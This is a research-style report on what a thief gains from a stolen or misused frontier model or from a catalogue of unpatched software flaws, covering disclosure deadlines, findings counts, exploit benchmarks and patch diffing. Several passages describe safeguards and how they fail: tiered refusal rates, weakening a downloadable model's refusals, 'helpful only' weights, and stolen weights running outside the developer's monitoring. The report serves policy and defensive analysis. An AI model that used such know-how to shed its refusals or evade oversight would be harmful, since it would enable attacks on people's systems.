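# Stolen or misused frontier AI models and the catalogue of unpatched software flaws

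## What does a stolen or misused frontier model put in someone's hands?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Since early 2026, the strongest have been able to search software for security flaws largely without human help, and they find flaws much faster than programmers repair them. A developer that uses such a model to search widely used software soon has a long list of unrepaired flaws.

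A foreign intelligence service might break into the developer's network and copy the model. A contractor hired to check the flaws the model finds might keep the ones that affect an operating system common in hospitals. An employee at a firm with permission to use the model for defence might use it against a competitor. Any of them could then attack computers through flaws for which no update exists yet.

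Someone who has the model can keep finding flaws in any software for as long as there are flaws to find. The catalogue, which stores earlier findings and their details, provides a finite set of flaws without the work of searching for them.

The question became a practical one on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The same day, its security researchers wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

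### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. To attack a system through a flaw, someone needs an exploit, which is working code or steps that use the flaw. Writing the exploit is a separate job and sometimes the harder one. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on shared hardware. The model could not turn that flaw into a working exploit.

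A patch is the software maker's fix for a flaw. A flaw with no patch is a zero-day, whether or not the maker knows about it. A flaw that is public and has a patch is an n-day, which attackers can still exploit because many users have not installed the patch. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Security teams often have to test an update first to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many updates require downtime.

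Many publicly known flaws have a numbered record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. One of them, CVE-2026-5194, is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could have used the model's exploit to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

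Good-faith researchers who find a flaw normally practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the software's maker in private and publish the details only after a patch or a deadline. The deadline pushes the maker to act while leaving it time to do so. For years it was usually 90 days, but it is now getting shorter. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, will move to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), reports that the company sends from 1 January 2027 will carry a deadline of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Both organisations said one reason was that a flaw one party finds with AI is increasingly likely to be found by someone else.

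The finder sets these deadlines for itself, and they can slip. In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet published some severe flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

### The life of a flaw

FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, supplies a real case. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, in the code that introduced the H.264 video format. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised that code. For the next 16 years human reviewers and automated tests missed it, although by Anthropic's account the tests had run the faulty line five million times. Mythos Preview found the flaw in early 2026. Anthropic reported it, and by 7 April the maintainers had patched it. Each service that uses FFmpeg then still had to install the corrected version. (As flaws go it was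 a modest one. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought a working exploit would be hard to build.)

Between 2010 and 2026, an attacker could have used this flaw only by first discovering it. The window is the time from when someone learns of a flaw until the affected systems are protected, so it opens at discovery, however old the mistake is. The finder, the software's maker and its users each experience a different part of the window.

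| Party | The window opens when | The window closes when |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | it discovers the flaw and has a secret to guard | it publishes the details |
| Maker | the report arrives | it releases a patch |
| User | anyone at all discovers the flaw | the user installs the patch |

Whether an attack works depends on the user's window, which lasts until they install the patch, and the user is usually the last to learn that it is open. For example, under the *90+30 policy* that Project Zero followed from 2021 until November 2026, if a maker released a patch 47 days after the report, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77, giving users 30 days to update. Someone who installed the patch on day 50 was safe well before publication, while someone who waited until day 100 spent 23 days with a flaw that anyone could look up.

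Project Zero calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". The team has now dropped the 30 extra days of secrecy because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Silvanovich thinks this makes the secrecy largely an illusion. The team now publishes the details on day 90, regardless of when the patch arrives.

AI has also lengthened the time between finding a flaw and reporting it. Each finding first needs triage, a check on whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Anthropic sends many of its findings to outside security firms, which reproduce each one before anyone reports it to the maintainer. The disclosure deadline runs from the report, so a flaw awaiting triage has no deadline and can wait a long time. On the public dashboard for its search of open-source software, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings and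 5,087 reports to maintainers by 2 November. Some candidates are duplicates or false alarms, but the real ones are zero-days known to the finder and, in most cases, still unknown to the software's maker.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos Preview, had found more than 500 severe flaws in open-source code. But it could rarely exploit what it found. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. The target was a test version without some of the browser's defences. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic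 had not trained it specifically to find or exploit flaws. The ability came with general improvement at writing and reasoning about code, which is a reason to expect it in other companies' models too.

Anthropic's staff had used an early version of the model since 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch. The public heard of the model sooner than the company intended because a configuration error on 26 March left thousands of unpublished files open on the internet, including a draft of the announcement, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026).

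Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Instead, it offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, did not, an omission that Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* calls conspicuous.

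Partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, through Anthropic's servers or those of three cloud providers. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. At first partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

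The 99% figure from launch day is weak evidence that software makers are slow to fix flaws. Anthropic's researchers had been searching for only several weeks, and they had people check the most severe findings before reporting them, so many makers had not yet heard about their flaws. The figure does show how much a thief could have taken that spring. The severity ratings were provisional, although outside experts who reviewed 198 of the reports agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases.

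Some outsiders thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks without causing comparable alarm. If that is right, Mythos Preview was less exceptional than its launch suggested, but a thief also had more than one company to steal such a model from. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and found it ahead of earlier models but unable to attack hardened networks reliably by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Even someone with full control of the model at that point would therefore have needed their own skill to attack a well-defended target.

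On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the program then offered Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and future models were to follow. The lowest level is for security teams that protect their own systems, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can also apply. The middle level adds simulated attacks on systems the user is authorized to test. The highest level covers power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Former Glasswing members enter it automatically, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

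### The model and the catalogue as loot

Someone stealing a frontier model wants its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. Approved users never have the weights. They send requests to a server and get answers back, and the developer safeguards that exchange with refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring.

*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test that gives an idea of how much these safeguards hold back. Anthropic tested the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, under different levels of access, with five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attack exercises per level. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. At the lowest level of the verification programme, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four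 succeeded. At the middle level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

Someone who misuses an approved account gets much of that ability, but has to use it on the developer's machines. The programme generally requires Anthropic to retain users' data so that it can watch for misuse, and Anthropic can cut off an account. Stolen weights run where the developer can't see them, without its filters or account checks. The weights still contain the refusals built in by training, but these offer limited protection. Anthropic's researchers could weaken the refusals of one downloadable model while it went on performing most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A thief might not need to do this if they stole the "helpful only" version that Anthropic also makes during training, which has no safeguards.

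How much a stolen model adds depends on which models anyone can get for free. The downloadable model in that experiment was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it can build complete exploits by itself. On a test with flaws in the Chrome browser's code, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By that measure, a thief who took Mythos Preview today would gain very little. A thief would gain more from the newest restricted models, but only until freely available ones catch up.

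A stolen catalogue loses value entry by entry as users install patches. Until then, the thief doesn't need to search for flaws or have the hardware and money to run a large model. According to Anthropic (2026), one of its records contains the project and code version, the flaw's location, a technical description, severity ratings and the steps to reproduce the problem. The thief would have this whole record, while for an unpatched flaw the public sees little more than a hash, a string of characters that lets outsiders check later that the record existed but does not reveal its contents.

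Some entries would be worthless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. A thief would also have to sort real flaws from false reports. An entry may not include an exploit, but a thief without the skill to write one could now ask a model that is free to download to write it.

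## How large is the catalogue of unpatched flaws, and who has copies?

The fullest public count, Anthropic's dashboard, covers one developer and one kind of software. It leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own products. The 2 November 2026 update covers a year of findings.

Anthropic counts findings at six stages.

| Stage | Count | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checks it |
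| Reviewed | 6,376 | candidates that one of six outside security firms has examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | reviewed candidates that the firm judged to be real (94.2%) |
| Reported | 5,087 | findings that maintainers have received, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched | 629 | reported flaws that maintainers have since fixed in a release |

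The reports reach maintainers by two routes, so subtracting one row of the table from another doesn't give a meaningful count. Outside firms checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports first. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to the maintainers without that check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything the model found. Subtracting the reported findings from the confirmed ones, for example, gives 922, but that isn't the size of any actual group of findings.

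It is more useful to compare the 6,009 confirmed findings with the 1,862 that were sent out after a firm's review. The difference is 4,147, and Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. But 4,147 is an upper limit on the number of those flaws, because the confirmed findings include some that somebody else had already reported and some marked "won't fix". The latter are real mistakes that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

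The candidates also contain duplicates, perhaps a great many. The number of reports fell in November because Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026) put the unreviewed reports at about 5,000 in early October, and 3,225 remained a few weeks later. If the candidates contain duplicates at the same rate, the 37,966 would shrink to about 24,000. That is a rough guess from a single correction, which also removed some findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

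The 94.2% figure can't be applied to the rest of the list either, because the firms look first at the findings that seem most severe. Nobody knows what the figure would be for the others.

The count of patches is probably too low, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to use Claude to search for the fix. But a patch is counted once the maintainers release it, and many users may not have installed it.

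With those cautions, a thief who copied everything in early November would have had up to 4,147 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to the maintainers. The thief would also have had about 4,460 more that Anthropic had reported but that had no known patch. The remaining candidates, roughly 28,000, had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported.

### How many of the entries are real and serious?

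The curl project has publicly tested the quality of the findings twice. In May 2026 it received the results of a Claude Mythos Preview scan, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of them, with low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Many people in the industry disagreed and attributed the result to curl's robust security, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. Their explanation has merit, because several other AI tools had already examined curl's code and prompted a couple of hundred corrections, which removed the flaws that were easy to find.

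The second test was the batch of 45 reports of which Stenberg had at first examined 34. They came in November from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends model-written reports to open-source projects with no human review. The team has now judged all of them, as Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no security consequence, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards: its suggested fix would have introduced the very flaw it warned about. Stenberg considers the reports good but far too eager to call a bug a vulnerability. (He adds that curl has also raised its own bar for what counts.)

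The model had rated 44 of these 45 findings low and one medium, so a thief looking for a way into a bank would not have started with them. Findings with high ratings have held up much better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 findings, in 48 projects, that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on one of the most widely used encryption libraries, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

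In May, Mythos Preview often exaggerated how serious a flaw was. Of 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as both real and deserving one of those two ratings. The November dashboard looks better, with the firms giving exactly the model's rating in 88.0% of 1,868 cases, but the two figures describe different groups. The May figure includes findings that turned out to be false, while the November figure covers only reviewed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those it had reported or planned to report.

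The November comparison also shows that the remaining exaggeration is mostly in Claude's critical ratings. Claude rated 302 of these findings critical, and the firms agreed on 170. They lowered most of the others one step, to high. They agreed with 1,079 of Claude's 1,128 high ratings. A thief who sorted the catalogue by Claude's ratings could therefore reliably find serious flaws, but would less reliably identify the very worst.

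Some critics have objected to Anthropic's record-keeping. Three weeks after the dashboard opened, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck, found that it omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE-numbered flaw he had seen in Anthropic's launch material. The dashboard showed 27 fixed findings, but the announcement had listed 88 published advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Several patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, which suggests that someone else had found those flaws first. Garrity also wanted the metrics behind each severity rating, which security teams normally set out using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

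Anthropic has since fixed part of this. The dashboard now lists CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, along with dozens of other numbered records. The description of a ledger record's contents still includes severity ratings but not CVSS metrics, so outsiders can compare the ratings but can't see how they were determined.

Mythos Preview may not have been needed to find these flaws. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear jump in the ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. Some of the claims that GPT-5.5 was just as good rested on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Records of high and critical flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing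 had also sharply increased spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

If Epoch AI is right about that, the flaws in the catalogue are real, but people with cheaper models may already have found some of them. A stolen copy would therefore reveal fewer new flaws to a capable attacker, though nearly all of them would still be new to an attacker who had never run such a search.

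### What companies hold outside the dashboard

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing have been searching their own code, most of which outsiders can't read. According to Anthropic, after one month most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, for a combined total of more than 10,000. That total may include Anthropic's own finds, because the opening sentence of the announcement counts them in it. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

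Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. The share fixed is probably higher than in open source, because a company can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.5 for security work flagged hundreds of possible issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The model then produced 24 working exploits for some of these issues that give an ordinary user full control of the system. OpenAI's researchers also confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD and reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than ten in Safari. These scattered figures are much smaller than Anthropic's, but an entry with a working exploit is worth more to a thief than a description alone.

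OpenAI also sells Codex Security, a tool that companies use to scan their own code. It found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws in its first 30 days of testing, according to *OpenAI Launches Codex Security*, an article by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. By June the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that an automatic check had classed more than 500,000 findings as fixed. OpenAI didn't say how many findings were still open.

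Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the two Chrome versions before the end of July 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google's models write a candidate fix for most of the flaws they find, which keeps down the number left unpatched. A separate security model had 55 confirmed findings in Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to ThaiCERT's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026).

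These numbers can't be added together because Anthropic's count starts with suspected flaws that haven't been checked, Google's starts with completed fixes, and OpenAI reports some of each. All three companies have also searched some of the same software.

### What the public ledger reveals

Anthropic keeps its published hashes in a ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic writes the details into a file with a fixed layout. It then runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public function that turns a file of any length into a 512-bit string called a hash. At first, Anthropic publishes only the hash and a date in the ledger. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash or to construct a second file with the same hash. When the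 disclosure window closes, Anthropic releases the file, and anyone can run the function on it and compare the result with the published hash. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the file since it published the hash.

Guessing doesn't help an attacker much either, because testing a guess against the ledger requires the file's exact contents, including the wording of the description and the recorded time of discovery.

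The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash, so an outsider who wants proof of the date needs a copy of the ledger from that time. The ledger also doesn't prove that Anthropic has listed everything, and most of the 37,966 candidates have no entry.

Once Anthropic has sent a report, the entry shows how severe the flaw is, so an attacker can count the critical flaws awaiting publication. The entry doesn't show which project the flaw affects.

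The hashes don't protect the files. If someone copies the files from Anthropic's computers, the ledger might even help the thief sell them, because a buyer could hash a stolen file and confirm that it was genuine.

### Where the full details sit

Everyone who checks or repairs a flaw needs its details, so the number of copies grows as the work goes on. The largest collection is Anthropic's tracker, which has to hold every candidate flaw, checked or unchecked.

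The six outside firms have received 6,376 of the findings. How Anthropic divides the work among them isn't public, but an even split would give each firm about a thousand. Entry for entry, the firms' files may be more useful to a thief than the full catalogue, because the firms start with the findings that look most severe and try to reproduce each one, so their files show which flaws are real and which are false alarms.

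After that the details go to the maintainers of 680 projects, whose security ranges from a large foundation's to that of one volunteer's email account. The 45 curl reports came in a single email, with code to reproduce each problem and in many cases a suggested patch. A break-in at one such inbox would expose one project, which is still serious if thousands of products include that project's library. Many maintainers prepare their fixes in private advisories on GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. The findings in Anthropic's ledger account for 503 GitHub advisories, which are stored on GitHub's servers before the projects publish them.

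Maintainers can also decide against secrecy. The curl team posted all 45 reports as public issues, under a new policy meant to let more people help with the work. The risk is small because the flaws are minor, but Anthropic had no control over the decision.

Some copies pass through intermediaries. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, ran Mythos scans on two of the foundation's projects, and how the foundation's security team then analysed the results.

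Since August, business customers have also been able to have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the findings without access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Companies that Anthropic never approved to use the model directly therefore now hold lists of flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits reviews findings for OpenAI in 19 open-source projects, and HackerOne and Calif help OpenAI with triage and disclosure. Because curl takes part in both developers' programmes, flaws in its code can end up in both catalogues.

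For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will aim to bring in an external coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The coordinator will then also have a copy of the report. About 1,450 of the reports on the November dashboard had no reply.

Google and others have founded Akrites, a project to take some of this load off maintainers. It is meant to be a central clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, with its own response team. That should reduce duplicate work, but it would also gather unpatched flaws from many projects in one place, and thieves have broken into such collections before.

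### What governments receive

Some governments can now search for flaws themselves. By June, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA had agreed with OpenAI on trusted access to its models for security work. Governments also learn of flaws through laws that require companies to report them.

Chinese rules in force since 1 September 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not a patch exists and whether or not anyone has exploited the flaws. The ministry's platform forwards the reports to the national computer emergency centre and to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security. The rules also forbid people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

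If a Chinese manufacturer learns of an unpatched flaw in its product from one of Anthropic's reports, it would therefore have to tell the state within two days, perhaps months before a fix. It is less clear how far the rules apply to foreign companies that do business in China.

The EU's duty is much narrower. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their product once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send a national response team and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. A flaw that only a researcher or an AI model has found doesn't trigger the duty, so almost all of Anthropic's catalogue falls outside it. If a thief began exploiting an entry, the manufacturer would have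 to report it after learning of the exploitation.

Dozens of security specialists objected to the draft law in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that the 24-hour rule would give many government agencies a live database of unpatched flaws, which would attract hackers and tempt intelligence services to use the flaws themselves. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour rule but allowed the national teams to delay passing on a report if sharing it would be dangerous.

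The objection is still partly valid, because every flaw in such a database would work in real attacks. But the database should be far smaller than Anthropic's tracker, and the first notices require general information about the flaw, not the steps to reproduce it.

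## How fast can a known flaw be turned into an attack?

A thief learns from an entry in a stolen catalogue where a flaw is and how to trigger it. Triggering it often only crashes the program. To attack someone, the thief still needs a reliable exploit, a target that runs the flawed version, a way to deliver the exploit, and a way to avoid detection. Many attacks also need a second flaw, because modern systems confine each program so that an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the whole computer.

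Writing the exploit is the step that AI has most clearly sped up. According to Xiao, Abbott and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), it was also the step that the shortage of human experts slowed most. Models can now also carry an attack from one computer to the next once they have access to a network. The evidence that they are getting better at avoiding detection is much weaker. Most published tests put the target within the model's reach from the start, so they don't measure how much AI helps an attacker find a victim or deliver the exploit.

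### From a crash to a working exploit

Anthropic published Cheng, Lucas and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* on 22 May 2026. The study used three tests, two of which came from universities.

Lee and Brumley (2026) objected in *ExploitBench* that earlier tests counted a crash as a success, although much of the difficult work comes after it. They tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the component of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, with its usual defences on. For each flaw, a model received a description and the patch, and had 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley scored 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants.

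The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flaw and caused crashes, but almost never got to the top of the scale. GPT-5.5 got there for one flaw, and only with OpenAI's own software around the model. Mythos Preview got there for 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report 21 because they also count a variant in which the software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley then verified the results.

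ExploitGym, the other university test, comes closer to the situation of someone with a stolen catalogue, because the model receives a description of each flaw together with an input that triggers it. The test contains 898 patched flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With two hours for each flaw and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, or 17%. Opus 4.6 exploited 15. (Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets through a different flaw from the one it had been given, which a thief wouldn't mind at all.)

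Even under these favourable conditions, Mythos Preview could not exploit most of the flaws in the two hours allowed. But a thief could keep trying for longer, and a single working exploit for a widely used program can be enough for an attack.

The remaining test, SCONE-bench, required models to find flaws as well as exploit them in 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model.

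These scores from May are well out of date. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, improved only modestly on such tests when it came out in June. But on 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

OpenAI worried about contamination, where a model has seen a test's problems or solutions during training, so it built a second test from 20 severe V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far less output. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit.

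The security company Irregular tested the same model on current software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Some tasks required finding a new flaw, and others required using a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra completed 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model completed any task in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

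OpenAI's account is more alarming. The company reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system. The two accounts may differ because human experts led those OpenAI assessments, or because the companies mean different things by "hardened".

Cheaper models have improved too. The security company Forescout tested 50 models in 2026, including free models and some from the criminal underground. Half could produce a working exploit without help, whereas a year earlier 93% had failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Forescout sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result, but its finding fits other evidence that exploit writing is no longer confined to one or two restricted models.

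### How a patch gives away the flaw

The change that fixes a flaw usually shows where the mistake was, and anyone can compare the program before and after the update. If the new version checks the length of a piece of text and the old one didn't, for example, an attacker can guess that overlong text triggers the flaw. The comparison is easiest with source code, but it also works on the finished program that users install. An update can therefore help attackers target people who haven't installed it.

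Open-source projects have an additional problem because a fix can become public before users can install it. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median delay between the public fix and the release was 19 days, which is quick by industry standards.

Working out an exploit from a patch used to take specialists a long time, which gave users time to update. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, though its makers used a leaked exploit and did not have to work one out from the patch. In 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks. The security company Mandiant examined 25 n-days in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

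Xiao and colleagues published their own experiment on 8 June 2026. They gave models 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and 21 patches for the Windows kernel from January and February. For Firefox, the models received the changed source code. For Windows, they received only the compiled program before and after the update, some automatic analysis of the differences, and Microsoft's public notice. The models had no internet access and made three attempts at each flaw. Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models for the experiment.

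The models first had to crash the unpatched version, which showed that they had located the flaw, and then turn the crash into an exploit. On Windows, a successful exploit gave a program with an ordinary user's permissions full control of the computer.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's engine | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Exploit Firefox's engine | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
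| Crash Windows | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Take full control of Windows | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash after about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. It finished all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. On Windows, it produced its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 in less than six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

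The times are for the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, so an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once to match them. The researchers had also analysed the Windows files beforehand, which took about two hours. Neither point changes the comparison with defenders much. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

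Xiao and colleagues go further than their results when they conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws, and experienced researchers had built the test environment. The exploits were also not complete attacks. The Firefox engine ran outside the browser, and an attacker would normally need another flaw to get from the engine to the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine.

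The ratings that companies use to decide which patches to install first may understate the risk from AI models. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". Microsoft's ratings reflect what human attackers find worth the effort, and a model that can be run for a few thousand dollars makes it affordable to try the rest.

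Himanshu Anand, a security researcher at Cloudflare, compared the code before and after several security patches for React, a popular framework for building websites. He reported having a working exploit 30 minutes later with a language model's help, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Experienced people used to need days for the same job. This is a single case, and Anand has more than ten years of experience, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

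A thief with a stolen entry loses much of the advantage once the patch is public, because anyone with a strong model may be able to catch up within hours. The thief would still be ahead on the first day, with an exploit ready before most users have updated.

### From one computer to a whole network

An exploit often gives an attacker access to only one program or computer. To steal a company's data or shut the company down, the attacker usually has to move through its network, collecting passwords and privileges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much of this models can do alone.

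In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on short, expert-level cybersecurity exercises. The model succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any exercise of that difficulty before April 2025.

AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its attempts reached their length limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

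The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

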